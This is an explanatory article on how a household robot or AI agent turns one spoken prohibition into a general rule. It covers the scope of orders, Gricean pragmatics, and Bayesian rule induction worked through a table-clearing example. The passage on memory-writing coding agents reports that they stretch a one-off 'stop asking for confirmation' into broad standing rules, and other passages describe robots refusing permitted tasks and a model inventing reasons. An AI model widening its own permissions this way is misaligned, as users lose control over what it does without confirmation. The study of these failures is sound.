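# Generalising from a single prohibition: how a robot can turn one order into a rule, and how the rule comes out too broad or too narrow

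## What a single prohibition leaves open

Generalising from a single prohibition means working out, from one order not to do something, which other cases the order covers. Household robots face this problem when a person stops them in the middle of a task. Language models, the systems behind chat assistants and software agents, face it when a user corrects them once and expects the correction to hold. Computer scientists treat it as a kind of rule induction, which means constructing a general rule from particular examples, but with only one example. Much of the useful vocabulary comes from philosophers of law, who have long studied the difference between an order and a rule.

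A robot that has heard one "don't" has to work out the rule before it can follow it. Machines are still poor at the easier task of following household rules they have been given. *LUDIUS* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of 750 scored episodes in simulated homes, gives models the week's household rules beforehand. It found that models tend to do worse when they must fulfil a request within those rules and safety constraints.

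### Twenty objects and one order

Suppose someone tells a robot to clear a table of 20 objects. Ana, Ben and Cem own five each, and the other five belong to nobody. Each of the three owns one mug, and a fourth mug has no owner. Five of the objects are red: two of Ana's, one of Ben's, one of Cem's, and a can that nobody owns. The robot reaches for Ana's red mug to throw it away, and she says, "Don't, that's mine."

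The scene and its numbers are invented for illustration. The layout follows a simulation in *That's Mine! Learning Ownership Relations and Norms for Robots* (Tan, Brawer and Scassellati, 2018), which gave a learning system 20 coloured blocks. Three owners had five blocks each, and the remaining five blocks had no owner.

The robot stops. What may it throw away next? Here are six candidate rules, that is, rules that would each explain the order.

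| Do not throw away... | Objects the rule forbids throwing away | Objects left to throw away |
|---|---|---|
| this mug | 1 | 19 |
| mugs | 4 | 16 |
| red things | 5 | 15 |
| Ana's things | 5 | 15 |
| anyone's things | 15 | 5 |
| anything | 20 | 0 |

All six rules forbid the act Ana stopped, because the object in the robot's hand is this mug, is a mug, is red, belongs to Ana, belongs to somebody, and is on the table. Ana's reason ("that's mine") surely makes a rule about ownership more likely than a rule about colour, and a robot can assign probabilities that reflect this. But the reason does not strictly exclude the other rules, and it leaves open whether she is protecting only this mug, all her things, or anybody's things.

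Any set of objects that includes the mug is consistent with the order, and 20 objects yield 2<sup>19</sup> = 524,288 such sets. Nobody would mean most of them (the mug, Ben's pen and the can, for example), but the robot can narrow them down to six only because a designer has already decided that rules can be based on ownership, colour and kind.

Two rules with the same count in the table can forbid different objects. "Red things" and "Ana's things" each forbid five objects, but only two objects fall under both rules. Rules that cover the same objects now can also differ later. "Ana's mugs" and "this mug" cover the same single mug until Ana brings a second one.

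The rules also differ in how easily the robot can apply them. A camera can pick out mugs and red things, but not Ana's things. Hashimoto, Taniguchi and colleagues (2026) point out in *Whose Is This?* that ownership is not directly observable and that the person using an object may only have borrowed it, like a child at a computer that belongs to someone else in the family. Citing earlier studies, Hu, Zuo and colleagues (2026) similarly warn in *EgoAsk* that models that can recognise the cups on a table cannot reliably infer from appearance whose they are, and that a robot may generalise a user's preferences wrongly even from examples the user has given. So the rule Ana most plausibly has in mind is among the harder ones for the robot to follow.

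### Orders, norms and claims

A norm here is a general rule that forbids, requires or allows actions in given circumstances. A prohibition is an order or rule that forbids an action. Ana has issued a prohibition, but it is unclear whether she has also stated a norm and, if so, which one.

Two further terms come from Tan and colleagues. An object-specific permission is a statement that one action on one particular object is forbidden or allowed, so "do not throw away this mug" counts as a permission. An ownership claim is a statement that a particular object belongs to a particular person. Ana's three words contain one of each.

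In *The Province of Jurisprudence Determined* (1832), the English jurist John Austin divided commands into laws, which oblige people to do or avoid a whole class of acts, and "occasional or particular" commands, which pick out specific acts. By this division, "leave that mug alone just now" is a particular command, while "never throw away Ana's things" has the generality of a law. Even the narrowest rule in the table, "Do not throw away this mug", could be either kind. It covers one act if Ana means now, and a class of acts if she means ever.

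### The directions in which scope can vary

A rule's scope is the set of objects, owners, actions, times and circumstances it applies to. The six candidate rules differ only in the object and the owner.

The order also leaves unclear which actions are forbidden. When Ana stopped the robot from throwing the mug away, she may also have meant that it shouldn't lift the mug or move it to the kitchen. A ban on lifting would rule out throwing the mug away too, since the robot must pick it up to put it in the bin, but a ban on throwing it away would still let the robot carry it to a shelf and continue clearing the table. *Learning and Sustaining Shared Normative Systems via Bayesian Rule Induction*, a 2024 paper on groups of agents that learn norms, defines a prohibition partly by the effect that must not occur. Under such a definition, a robot that nudges the mug off the table and into the bin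 has broken the rule, even though it didn't "throw" the mug.

For the remaining directions the philosopher Georg Henrik von Wright supplied a checklist. In *The Analysis of Norms*, a chapter of his *Norm and Action*, he separated six components of any prescription:

- its character (whether something must, may or must not happen)
- its content (the thing commanded, permitted or prohibited)
- its condition of application
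- its authority (who issues it)
- its subject (whom it addresses)
- its occasion (when it holds)

The subject and occasion of a prohibition can each be particular or general. Ana was speaking to this robot, but she would presumably be just as annoyed if a second robot or a tidy guest did the same thing. The order may lapse in ten minutes, if she just hadn't finished her coffee, or it may last as long as she owns the mug. We can't tell from her grammar whom the order covers or how long it lasts. Tan and colleagues left both questions for future work. Their system learns only norms about its own actions and cannot represent a loan.

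These directions vary independently. Austin noticed this when he rejected the view that a law is a command addressed to everybody. If a sovereign orders a halt to all corn already shipped for export, the order binds the whole community but is not a law, because it concerns particular acts. A father's standing rule for one child is general even though it binds only that child. So even if a person was speaking only to the robot, the robot cannot infer that she was speaking only about this mug.

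A prohibition may also apply only in some circumstances. *What am I allowed to do here?*, a 2020 study with the Pepper robot, ties each norm to a context, so the same action can be acceptable in one room and forbidden in another. Ana may not mind the robot throwing away her things if she put them in the recycling box herself.

The prohibition also leaves its exceptions open, the most obvious being the owner's consent. If Ana later hands the robot the mug, now cracked, and tells it to throw it out, a robot that has stored "never throw away Ana's things" with no exception will refuse the one person entitled to decide. Logicians who study norms have a standard way to handle this. In *What if Pinocchio Were a Reinforcement Learning Agent* (2026), a thesis on agents that follow norms, one norm defeats another when it creates an exception to the other and the agent can infer that the condition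 for the exception holds. "The robot may throw away a thing if its owner agrees" would defeat the prohibition whenever the robot knows that the owner agrees, so for Ana's mug, Ben's agreement would not be enough.

If the rules can also vary in action (throwing away only, moving as well, lifting as well), subject (this robot, any robot) and duration (today, for good), the six candidates become 6 × 3 × 2 × 2 = 72. Allowing exceptions would add more.

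### Two ways to get it wrong

Over-generalisation is applying a prohibition to cases it was not meant to cover, and under-generalisation is failing to apply it to cases it was. Suppose Ana meant all her things and nothing else. A robot that settles on "anyone's things" over-generalises to ten objects. A robot that settles on "this mug" under-generalises and leaves four of Ana's things unprotected. A robot that settles on "red things" does both, sparing three objects that are not hers and binning three that are. A designer cannot fix the problem just by making the robot more or less cautious, because a rule can protect the right number of objects and still protect the wrong ones.

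The two rules cause different kinds of harm. If one of Ana's other things is a photograph, the robot that learned "this mug" throws the photograph away, and she does not get it back. If Ben asks the robot to throw out his own half-eaten lunch, the robot that learned "anyone's things" without an exception refuses, and the food rots on the table.

"Not meant to cover" refers to what Ana meant, but Ben and Cem probably do not want their things in the bin either. Tan and colleagues note that someone who says "Don't touch my stuff!" almost never means everybody's stuff, even though the wider rule may be one the robot ought to learn. A robot that keeps Ben's things out of the bin may therefore be doing the right thing because it misread Ana. Whether it passes a test can depend on whether the test marks it against the speaker's meaning or the household's actual rules.

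Liang, Fernández Fisac and colleagues (2026) formally define over-generalisation in *The Memory Trap*, for software agents that write notes to themselves between sessions. Let sc(H) be the situations in which what the agent learned from an interaction H is warranted, and sc(m) the situations that its note m covers. The note over-generalises when it covers at least one situation in which the lesson is not warranted, that is, when sc(m) \ sc(H) ≠ ∅. Swapping the two terms gives a definition of under-generalisation, sc(H) \ sc(m) ≠ ∅, which they do not need. The rule "red things" meets both conditions, so it is both too broad and too narrow.

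They also measured how often it happens. In simulated low-stakes coding chores, a user told the agent to stop asking for confirmation, and the agent then wrote a note. Across five models, 69 to 94% of the notes stated a standing rule for future sessions. On a five-level scale of breadth, 93% of 599 notes were broader than the instruction, by about two levels on average. This is good evidence that current agents stretch a one-off remark. It is weaker evidence about prohibitions, because the remark was a permission and the figures don't show that the same agents would stretch a "don't" as readily. Stretching a permission also has the opposite effect from stretching a prohibition, since it leads the agent to act where it should have held back, as reading a prohibition too narrowly does.

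### Why nobody can write the list in advance

Avoiding these problems by telling the robot beforehand what it may do with each object would take 60 object-specific permissions for this table and three actions. The list would be out of date as soon as someone put down a newspaper. Tan and colleagues describe a rubbish-collecting robot that should discard an empty soda can but keep an unopened one and a cherished photograph, without a list of permissions for every possible object. A list by type of object would also fail, because the full and empty cans may be the same product.

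Economists and lawyers know this difficulty from contracts. In *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment*, Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield (2018) collect the reasons why no contract covers every case, and argue that most of them also apply to the objectives designers give machines. People cannot think of every contingency, and writing down the ones they do think of takes time and money. Some things that matter cannot be observed or described unambiguously, and ownership on a shared table seems to be an example. They conclude that misspecified objectives are "routine, predictable, and largely unavoidable".

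They define the alignment problem as the one that arises when the objective a designer specifies differs from what the people concerned value. Ana's mug is a small example. A robot that learned only "this mug" and then bins her photograph has disobeyed nobody, because she said nothing about the photograph and somebody did ask for a clear table. It has failed only by the standard of what she wanted but didn't say.

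People cope with such gaps constantly. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield borrow an example from earlier work on AI safety, in which a robot is rewarded for carrying boxes across a room and a vase later appears in its path. The robot knocks the vase over because its reward doesn't account for vases. A human worker whose contract doesn't cover vases either walks around it, because she infers an unwritten term from law, custom and the prospect of blame. In *Inferring the Unspoken*, Xu, Yang and colleagues (2025) make the general point that speakers say only what their listeners cannot work out for themselves. An agent told to "prepare an apple" has to decide for itself whether to wash it or cut it.

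A robot that plays safe by touching nothing, the last rule in the table, leaves all 20 objects where they were, against the wishes of whoever asked for them to be cleared. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield raise the same difficulty for a blanket instruction to minimise impact. In their example, people won't care about the vase if the boxes hold medical equipment that injured people urgently need, but they may care a great deal if the vase is sacred. No default is right in all such cases, so the robot needs a way to tell them apart.

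Another remedy, borrowed from contracts, is to leave a gap on purpose and fill it when more information arrives. Ana's interruption works rather like that. It supplies a missing term when the case comes up, but only for one mug. The robot still has 19 objects in front of it, and its best clue about them is how she phrased her objection.

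## Working out what the speaker said

"Don't, that's mine" names no action, states no rule and identifies the object only as "that". People fill in the rest so quickly that they rarely notice. A robot has to fill it in step by step before it can compare rules.

### Three messages in one reprimand

Tan and colleagues analyse a nearly identical case. A cleaning robot reaches for a mug that nobody seems to be using, to carry it to the sink, and someone says, "Don't, that's Casey's!" They find at least three pieces of information in the reprimand: an ownership claim (the mug belongs to Casey), an object-specific permission (the robot should not pick it up) and a norm (the robot should not pick it up *because* it belongs to Casey). Other orders convey fewer of these.

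| Order | Ownership claim | Object-specific permission | General rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Don't, that's Casey's!" | yes | yes | implied |
| "Don't throw this wallet away" | no | yes | no |
| "This is my desk" | yes | no | no |
| "Don't touch dirty things" | no | no | stated |
| "Don't touch that wallet, it's dirty" | no | yes | implied |

"This is my desk" doesn't forbid anything by itself. If the robot already has a rule about other people's desks, it can apply that rule; otherwise it has only learned whose desk it is. "Don't throw this wallet away" does forbid something, but the robot can't tell from it what to do with the next wallet.

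The reprimands about Casey's mug and the dirty wallet each combine an order with a fact. Neither speaker states a rule, but the fact would be irrelevant unless some rule connected it to the order. Logicians call an argument with an unstated premise an enthymeme. In the mug example, the stated premise is that the mug is Casey's, the conclusion is that the robot should leave it alone, and the unstated premise is the rule.

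Both "don't pick up Casey's things" and "don't pick up anybody's things" could be the missing premise. "Don't pick up red things" fits badly even if the mug is red, because the speaker would then have had no reason to mention Casey. So the third message is less definite than the word "norm" suggests. Taken literally, "because it belongs to Casey" is a claim about one mug, and the robot still has to decide whether what matters in other cases is that the owner is Casey or that there is an owner at all.

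A robot holding Ana's mug can easily tell what "that" refers to, but it would have more trouble if it were carrying a full tray. Norms can help. Abrams, Eskandari Miandoab and colleagues (2026), in *Where Norms and References Collide*, give the example of someone in a shared kitchen who asks for a mug when one mug is clean and two hold leftover coffee. The listener passes the clean one, unless they are washing up. The researchers gave 210 people short scenes with ambiguous orders to a robot, then kept the 51 scenes in which the object they expected won or tied for the most votes. Even in those, the share of answers that picked only that object ranged from 31 to 65% across the groups of norms. Language models applied such norms inconsistently, sometimes even across nearly identical scenes. Relying on norms is also circular, since the robot needs some of them to understand the order from which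 it should learn another.

### What speakers leave out

In *Logic and Conversation* (1975), the philosopher Paul Grice described conversation as a cooperative activity and listed maxims that cooperative speakers follow. The maxim of quantity is to give as much information as the exchange requires and no more, and the maxim of relevance is to stick to what bears on the matter. Listeners expect speakers to follow these maxims, so they draw conclusions from what a speaker did not say. If a host says that some of the guests have left, we conclude that others are still there, because otherwise she would have said "all".

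Tan and colleagues cite these maxims to support two assumptions about people who instruct robots. The first is that speakers leave out conditions they think are obvious from the context. "Don't touch my stuff!" may mean "Don't touch my stuff while I'm using it!" The second is that speakers don't add specifics when they mean something more general. Someone who wanted the robot to leave everybody's stuff alone would have no reason to say "my", which narrows the order to a smaller set of things, so "Don't touch my stuff!" almost never means "Don't touch people's stuff!"

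Together, the two assumptions imply that the intended rule may be narrower than the literal wording but is seldom broader, so Tan and colleagues' learning algorithms try to add conditions to the rule a person states. If Ana had said "Don't throw away my stuff", the robot could assume that the rule covers at most her five objects, then check whether the context narrows it further. But the robot can't tell from the maxims *which* condition she left out, because a person might think "while I'm using it", "unless I ask you to" or "today" too obvious to mention.

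But Ana did not state a rule. She said "Don't" about one mug, and a robot that took every reprimand that narrowly could not learn from one how to treat a second object. The reason she added, "that's mine", lets the robot generalise. "Don't" would have been enough to save the mug, so by the maxim of quantity the reason should convey something more. This argument is weaker than it looks, since people also give reasons out of politeness or to head off the question "why not?"

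### Remarks that work as orders

Ana could have left out the "Don't", and a person would still have stopped. Some recent robots can act on remarks like this. *Hi Robot* (Shi, Ichter and colleagues, 2025) describes a table-clearing robot that puts a bowl back down when the user says "that's not trash". One model reads the camera images and the user's typed or spoken words, then issues a short command to a second model that moves the arm. The first model runs again every second, and immediately when the user interrupts. To train it, the researchers had another model invent plausible interruptions for recorded robot footage. A version trained without this data ignored remarks such as "this is not trash".

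This robot obeys a correction such as "leave it alone" in the moment, and the user can then signal that it may resume its previous command. The design has no step that turns the correction into a rule for the next bowl.

The part of a robot that controls movement still handles indirect wording poorly. In tests that *RoboThink* (2026) reports, rewordings such as "The stove needs to be on now" for "turn on the stove" made a trained robot fail about half its episodes. Its performance recovered when a language model first rewrote indirect requests as plain commands. For Ana's mug, that would mean turning "that's mine" into something like "put the mug back". Understanding the correction may not be enough if the robot is already halfway through the wrong task. After three short runs of movement, one robot completed the corrected task in only 7% of episodes. The two robots that *RoboThink* covers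 succeeded in 91% and 100% of episodes when they first retraced their movements.

The strongest current models seem to understand indirect remarks most of the time. On the simulated household benchmark by Kim and colleagues, the best model from each of six developers passed, on average, about 88% of the episodes on pragmatics, the skill of inferring what a speaker means from wording and context. In one kind of episode, the robot asks whether to clear a cup and the resident replies, "The table will have a bit more room now." The robot should clear only that cup. Kim and colleagues thus decide in advance that a permission covers only the object the robot asked about, and for refusals they check only that the robot doesn't deliver the refused object. A high score therefore doesn't show that a model can tell how far a prohibition extends.

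Other tests of corrections avoid prohibitions or concern how to perform an action. *Do VLAs Really Follow Instructions?* (2026) used a language model to write one set of corrections, with a prompt that ruled out "don't", "never" and "stop". The user study in *A Few Words Go a Long Way* (2026) tested whether a correction carries over from one task to a related one, but its example is "grasp the cup from the top".

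### What she meant and what her order is evidence for

Tan and colleagues nevertheless allow that the robot should learn the wider norm. The two positions are compatible because what Ana meant is a separate question from what the robot can learn, from her saying it, about the rules people live by. Someone who shouts "there's a queue!" at a man pushing in means that he should go to the back. The shout is also good evidence that people queue here, and a newcomer who overheard it would be silly to ignore that just because the speaker was talking only to that man.

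The missing premise justifies moving from the first to the second. Ana expected "That's mine" to be enough, and those words can only stop a listener who already accepts that owners have a say in what happens to their things. So she was probably relying on a rule she did not make, and that rule would protect Ben's pen for the same reason.

The inference would be wrong if Ben and Cem share everything and only Ana is particular about her things. One order from Ana cannot rule this out, so much of the support for the wider norm has to come from what the robot's designers already know about households. "Don't, that's Casey's!" seems somewhat better evidence for the norm, because the speaker is protecting a mug that isn't hers.

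The robot should also keep track of whether it is relying on Ana's order or on a household norm. Suppose it spares Ben's pen and Ana later says, "Throw away whatever you like." This lifts the protection if it came from her order, but if it came from a household norm, only Ben can lift it.

The FLEX system does not make this distinction. In *Flexible Language-Guided Representation Editing for Adaptive Robot Behavior* (2026), a user tells a coffee-carrying robot, "Don't spill coffee on my laptop!" A language model adds the laptop to the features the robot considers, infers a higher-level intent behind the correction, and then widens "laptop" to all electronic devices. The paper treats the result as what the user truly intended. By Tan and colleagues' second assumption, this is too broad, since a speaker who meant all electronics could have said so. Yet the robot obviously ought to keep the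 coffee away from her phone too, because her purpose, preventing damage, covers the phone whether or not she thought of it. The widened rule also omits the word "my", so it protects everybody's devices.

In simulated tasks where the robot only had to widen a feature, FLEX scored 0.91 on a scale where 1 is the best possible behaviour, against 0.59 for a system that could only add features. Twelve people also typed corrections of their own, but the researchers had chosen the correct rule beforehand (avoid electronics when carrying coffee, for example) and showed participants the path the robot should take. The results show that FLEX can recover a broad rule when the broad rule is correct, but they don't measure how often people who mention a laptop want a broad rule. The researchers acknowledge that the method fails for personal or counterintuitive preferences. If Ana is the only one who minds,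 her preference would presumably count as personal.

### From "don't" to "forbidden"

A bare "don't" may also be mere advice, as in "Don't approach rattlesnakes." Partington, Kamtekar and Nichols (2025), in *Norms emerge through iterated learning*, tested whether people still take such advice as a rule. Their participants, all English-speaking adults in the United States, read about an island with two invented groups, the Hibbles and the Glerks. In one of five scenarios, purple berries were poisonous to Glerks. The text mentioned no rule. Participants imagined being a Glerk parent, wrote down what they would tell their child, and rated on six-point scales whether eating the berries was forbidden, allowed, punished and so on. The next "generation" read only one of these messages, drawn at random, and then did the same. There were four generations, plus a baseline group that read the original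 text and gave ratings without writing anything.

The main study recruited 2,240 people and analysed 1,859. Over the generations the reasons dropped out, and more people wrote only "Don't eat the purple berries." The average rating for "forbidden" rose from 3.48 in the baseline group to 4.32 in the fourth generation, and the rating for "punished" rose from 3.21 to 3.82. Both rose by less than a point but crossed the midpoint of 3.5.

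The second study, with 295 people after exclusions, provides better evidence for the inference itself. The original text in that study described the berries as merely "icky". Participants who received a bare directive rated eating the berries 1.25 points higher on "forbidden" and 1.31 points lower on "allowed" than those who received a directive with a reason. Some of the "bare" directives used phrases such as "not allowed to", which practically state a rule, but Partington and colleagues report that their main results hold when they analyse plain imperatives separately.

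The effect also appeared when people imagined teaching a newcomer instead of a child, although the ratings for "allowed" and "permitted" did not change significantly. When the original text contained a rule, the rule remained through all four generations.

So Ana can probably expect a human listener to treat her "Don't" as binding, and a robot that treats it as a helpful tip would surprise her. The experiments don't show how far the ban should reach, because participants read about purple berries in general and didn't have to generalise from one berry to the rest.

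### What a reason adds

In the "icky" study, a stated reason made the ban less strict, presumably because disgust is a poor reason to punish anyone. "That's mine" probably doesn't have this effect, because it appeals to a right and so supports the prohibition. Partington and colleagues did not test reasons that appeal to rights.

The reason a speaker gives also affects what a prohibition covers and when it ends. "Don't touch that wallet, it's dirty" also covers a dirty plate that nobody owns, and ends once someone cleans the wallet. If the speaker's reason is "it's mine" instead, the prohibition covers her clean keys too, and ends when she gives the wallet away. If Ana had said, "Don't, I haven't finished my coffee", the robot should also have left alone a paper cup with her coffee in it, even if nobody owned the cup, and could have taken the mug away once it was empty.

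When the reason for a prohibition gets lost, the prohibition can spread to a group it never concerned. In another of the studies, the berries were poisonous only to Hibbles. By the fourth generation, 44% of participants, speaking as Glerks, were telling their own children not to eat the berries and giving no reason.

People also replace lost reasons with new ones. In the "icky" study, the average rating for "unsafe" climbed from 2.68 in the first generation to 4.62 in the fourth. A robot that stores "never throw away the red mug" without "because it is Ana's" risks a similar mistake. It can't tell that the rule should change when Ana gives the mug to Ben, and if Ben asks why he can't throw it out, a language model may well make up a reason.

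### Who may forbid

The robot should presumably take a bare "Don't" more seriously from a resident than from a passing guest. Partington and colleagues suggest that people may not infer a rule from a speaker who seems to lack authority, but they leave this for future work. Giving a reason can make up for missing authority. When a guest says "that's Casey's", the prohibition depends on Casey's ownership, so the guest only has to be right about who owns the object.

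When a speaker says "that's mine", her right to forbid rests on her own claim. Tan and colleagues' robot takes such claims at face value, and if two people claim the same object, it records them as joint owners. In a video demonstration, the robot refused a second user's order to throw away an object that it had classed as the first user's. The second user then claimed the object as his alone and repeated the order, and the robot threw it away. Ben could therefore get Ana's mug thrown away by falsely claiming that it was his alone.

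Checking the claim against a language model's judgement helps only where ownership is fairly clear. In *Who Owns That?*, Xiao, Wu and colleagues (2026) asked 108 people in China and 24 configurations of language models to divide 100 points of ownership among rival claimants in 42 disputed cases. People split into distinct camps in 14 cases, while the models did so in only 5. Over a shared tent, one camp of people gave the original buyer about half the points and the other gave her all of them, but the models gave her 70, matching neither camp. The models also tended to divide ownership more evenly than people did, which is a problem for a robot that has to decide whether one person's "no" is enough. However, the cases were contested by design, and ownership of an everyday object such as a mug is usually easier to judge.

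Someone other than Ana may also have given the robot its task. Kim and colleagues define "repair" as adjusting or stopping an action when the person who requested it changes or withdraws the request. If Cem asked for a clear table, Ana's interruption doesn't fit this definition and is instead a conflict between two people's wishes. Every model they tested did worst on the episodes about managing several people, and the best model on those episodes, GPT-6 Astra, passed 77% of them.

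The speaker's authority also limits what an order covers. Ana owns five of the things on the table, so she can forbid the robot to throw those away, but she has no authority over Ben's or Cem's. If the robot spares all fifteen owned objects, it must have a reason other than her order for sparing the other ten.

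## Weighing the possible rules

Since Ana's reason favours the ownership rules without excluding the others, a robot that commits to one rule straight away loses track of how close the others came. It can instead give every candidate rule a probability and adjust the probabilities when somebody speaks. Bayes' rule, a theorem of probability theory, fixes the size of the adjustment:

P(h | d) = P(d | h) × P(h) ÷ Σ ( P(d | h′) × P(h′) )

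Here h is a candidate rule, d is what the robot observed, and the sum runs over all the candidates. The *prior*, P(h), is how probable the rule was before the order. The *likelihood*, P(d | h), is how probable the observation would be if h were the rule. The *posterior*, P(h | d), is how probable the rule is after the order. Dividing by the sum only makes the posteriors add up to 1, so a rule becomes more probable when the observation is more likely under that rule than under the others.

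The formula assumes that exactly one candidate rule is true. Real households have several norms at once, so the agents in *Learning and Sustaining Shared Normative Systems via Bayesian Rule Induction* give each norm its own probability, which also gives a probability for any set of norms. Six norms form 64 sets, and each additional norm doubles that number, so the agents only approximate these probabilities. When Ana gives a single order, it seems reasonable to assume that one rule is behind it.

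### The size principle

A designer can base the priors on what she knows about households. The likelihood also requires an account of how the mug came to be the example. In *Word Learning as Bayesian Inference*, Xu and Tenenbaum (2007) give such an account for a similar problem, in which a child hears one Dalmatian called a "dog" and has to work out what else the word covers. They assume that the speaker picks examples at random from the things the word covers.

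For prohibitions, the assumption is that someone picks the example at random from the objects the rule forbids throwing away. If rule h covers |h| objects, the likelihood of the mug is therefore 1/|h| when the mug is one of them and 0 when it isn't. For n independent examples, all covered by h, the likelihood is (1/|h|)<sup>n</sup>.

Under the size principle, a rule covering fewer cases gains more support from each example that fits it. A random example would be Ana's mug one time in four if the rule were "mugs", but only one time in twenty if it were "anything". The narrower rule's advantage grows exponentially with the number of examples. Xu and Tenenbaum describe this as noticing a suspicious coincidence, since four Dalmatians in a row would be an odd sample if the word being learned covered all dogs. Nichols, Kumar and colleagues argue in *Rational Learners and Moral Rules* (2016) that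 the same principle could lead children to read moral rules narrowly when they have little evidence.

### Working the example

Suppose the designer gives the two ownership rules a prior of 0.35 each, because people usually protect things that belong to somebody. "This mug" and "mugs" get 0.10 each, and "red things" and "anything" get 0.05 each. These numbers, like all the probabilities for Ana's table, are invented for illustration.

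Multiplying each prior by 1/|h| gives 0.10, 0.025, 0.01, 0.07, 0.023 and 0.0025, in the order of the table below. These add up to about 0.231, and dividing each by that sum gives the posteriors in the fourth column.

| Do not throw away... | Objects | Prior | After "Don't" | After "Don't, that's mine" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| this mug | 1 | 0.10 | 0.43 | 0.10 |
| mugs | 4 | 0.10 | 0.11 | 0.03 |
| red things | 5 | 0.05 | 0.04 | 0.01 |
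| Ana's things | 5 | 0.35 | 0.30 | 0.64 |
| anyone's things | 15 | 0.35 | 0.10 | 0.21 |
| anything | 20 | 0.05 | 0.01 | 0.003 |

After a bare "Don't", the narrowest rule is the most probable, although its prior was less than a third of that for "Ana's things". The probability of "Anyone's things" has dropped from 0.35 to 0.10 only because that rule covers so many objects.

Ana's reason is a second piece of evidence. Suppose she would say "that's mine" with probability 0.9 if either ownership rule were behind her order, and with probability 0.1 otherwise. Multiplying each rule's current probability by the matching number and dividing by the new sum gives the last column, where "Ana's things" leads clearly. Only the ratio between the two numbers matters, so 0.45 and 0.05 would give the same result. A ratio of about 1.4 to one is enough for "Ana's things" to overtake "this mug".

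The least well supported of these numbers is probably the 0.1 for "this mug". Someone who cares only about this mug, perhaps because her coffee is still in it, could easily say "that's mine" too. If that probability is 0.5 instead, "this mug" ends up at 0.36 and "Ana's things" at 0.46, which is only a small lead.

### From rules to objects

The robot has to decide about objects, so it needs the probability that throwing away a particular object is forbidden. It gets this by adding up the posteriors of all the rules that cover the object:

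- Ana's blue pen falls under "Ana's things", "anyone's things" and "anything", so the probability is 0.64 + 0.21 + 0.003, or about 0.86.
- Ben's white plate falls only under "anyone's things" and "anything", which gives about 0.22.
- The red can that nobody owns falls under "red things" and "anything", which gives about 0.013.

A robot that kept only the most probable rule would treat the pen as certainly protected and the plate as certainly free. The subset principle, an older method from research on language learning, always selects the narrowest rule that fits. A robot using it would settle on "this mug" and throw away the pen as well. Xu and Tenenbaum consider this method far too conservative when there is only one example, although its results approach those of the Bayesian calculation as examples accumulate. Adding up the probabilities of all the rules that cover Ben's plate gives a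 22% chance that it is protected. What the robot should do about that chance depends on how bad each mistake would be.

### Who chose the mug?

The size principle assumes that someone chose the mug from among the forbidden objects, but nobody did. The robot reached for it, perhaps because it was nearest, and Ana reacted.

Psychologists distinguish two ways a learner can come across an example. In *strong sampling*, the example is drawn from the set the learner is trying to identify. In *weak sampling*, the example turns up independently of that set and happens to fall inside it. Under weak sampling, every rule that fits the example has the same likelihood, however many objects the rule covers.

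Ana's reprimand is much closer to weak sampling. Suppose the robot picks its first object at random, and Ana objects whenever the rule forbids throwing it away. If the rule is "this mug", the chance of an objection is 1 in 20, and the object is then certain to be the mug. If the rule is "anyone's things", the chance of an objection is 15 in 20, and the chance that the object is then this particular mug is 1 in 15. Multiplying the two chances gives 1/20 under either rule. The size principle uses only the second chance, which is 15 times higher under the narrow rule. It leaves out the chance that the robot's first pick brings an objection at all, which is 15 times lower under the narrow rule and exactly cancels that advantage.

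Xu and Tenenbaum likewise conclude that when learners choose their own examples, the likelihood depends only on whether a hypothesis fits those examples. People in their experiments did generalise more broadly when they chose the examples themselves. Across the five replications in *Understanding the Effect of Social Context on Learning*, Lewis and Frank found the same effect, though it was smaller.

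Changing this one assumption, with the same priors and the same reason, gives different answers for the three objects:

| Object | Size principle | Equal likelihood for every fitting rule |
|---|---|---|
| Ana's blue pen | 0.86 | 0.96 |
| Ben's white plate | 0.22 | 0.48 |
| unowned red can | 0.013 | 0.015 |

The probabilities for the pen and the can hardly change, but the probability for Ben's plate more than doubles. A designer who applies the size principle to reprimands out of habit therefore builds a robot that is too likely to throw away other people's things.

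More examples widen the gap. Suppose Ana has protected her mug, her blue pen and her photograph. Ignoring her reasons, only "Ana's things", "anyone's things" and "anything" fit all three. If she chose the objects herself to show the robot what she meant, each one multiplies the odds of "Ana's things" over "anyone's things" by 3, or by 27 in all, and the probability that the rule covers Ben's plate falls to 0.04. If the robot happened to reach for those three and she stopped it each time, the probability is 0.53, because the robot has never touched anything of Ben's and so has learned nothing about how people would react if it did.

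The size principle also requires the robot to count the objects a rule covers, and there is no obvious place to stop counting. The table holds 20 objects, but Ana presumably doesn't want her things thrown away in the bedroom either. Suppose the house holds 300 objects, of which 20 are mugs, 30 are red, 100 are Ana's and 280 belong to somebody. If everything else stays the same, the probability for her blue pen drops from 0.86 to 0.29. The count doesn't matter under equal likelihood, which is another reason to prefer that assumption for reprimands.

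Equal likelihood is still an approximation, because Ana chose whether to speak. She may object every time someone touches a mug she treasures but only occasionally enforce a general norm about property. The likelihoods then differ because she objects more readily under the mug rule, not because the rules cover different numbers of objects.

The robot's actions before the reprimand are also evidence. In Xu and Tenenbaum's framework, any hypothesis that includes a negative example (a case that the word does *not* apply to) has zero likelihood. If the robot had already binned the red can in front of Ana and she had said nothing, it could rule out "red things" and "anything". That would be rash if she was looking at her phone, because she may not have noticed.

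When the speaker does pick the example, the size principle applies. For instance, Ana might walk up to the table before the robot starts, hold up the mug and say, "Don't throw away things like this." If a robot can't tell whether the speaker picked the example, it can average the two accounts. With equal weight on each, the probability for Ben's plate is 0.28. But after a reprimand the robot should usually be able to tell, because its own log records who moved first.

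### How much one order leaves to the priors

One order can do little to separate "Ana's things" from "anyone's things". Both rules cover the mug, and the calculation assumes that "that's mine" is equally probable under both. Under the size principle, the order triples the odds in favour of "Ana's things", because that rule covers 5 objects and the other covers 15. Under equal likelihood, the order doesn't change the odds the designer set.

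Suppose the designer keeps the other four priors fixed and divides the remaining 0.70 differently between the two ownership rules.

| Prior for "Ana's things" and "anyone's things" | Ana's pen, size principle | Ben's plate, size principle | Ben's plate, equal likelihood |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.60 and 0.10 | 0.89 | 0.05 | 0.14 |
| 0.35 and 0.35 | 0.86 | 0.22 | 0.48 |
| 0.10 and 0.60 | 0.80 | 0.54 | 0.83 |

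The first row would suit a household in which Ben and Cem share everything and only Ana is particular about her things. The last would suit one where everybody expects their things to be left alone. Ana's pen is probably off limits in either case. The probability that Ben's plate is off limits runs from 0.05 to 0.83, depending on assumptions the designer made before Ana gave the order. A robot that reports 0.83 after one order may seem to have learned a household norm that its designer built in.

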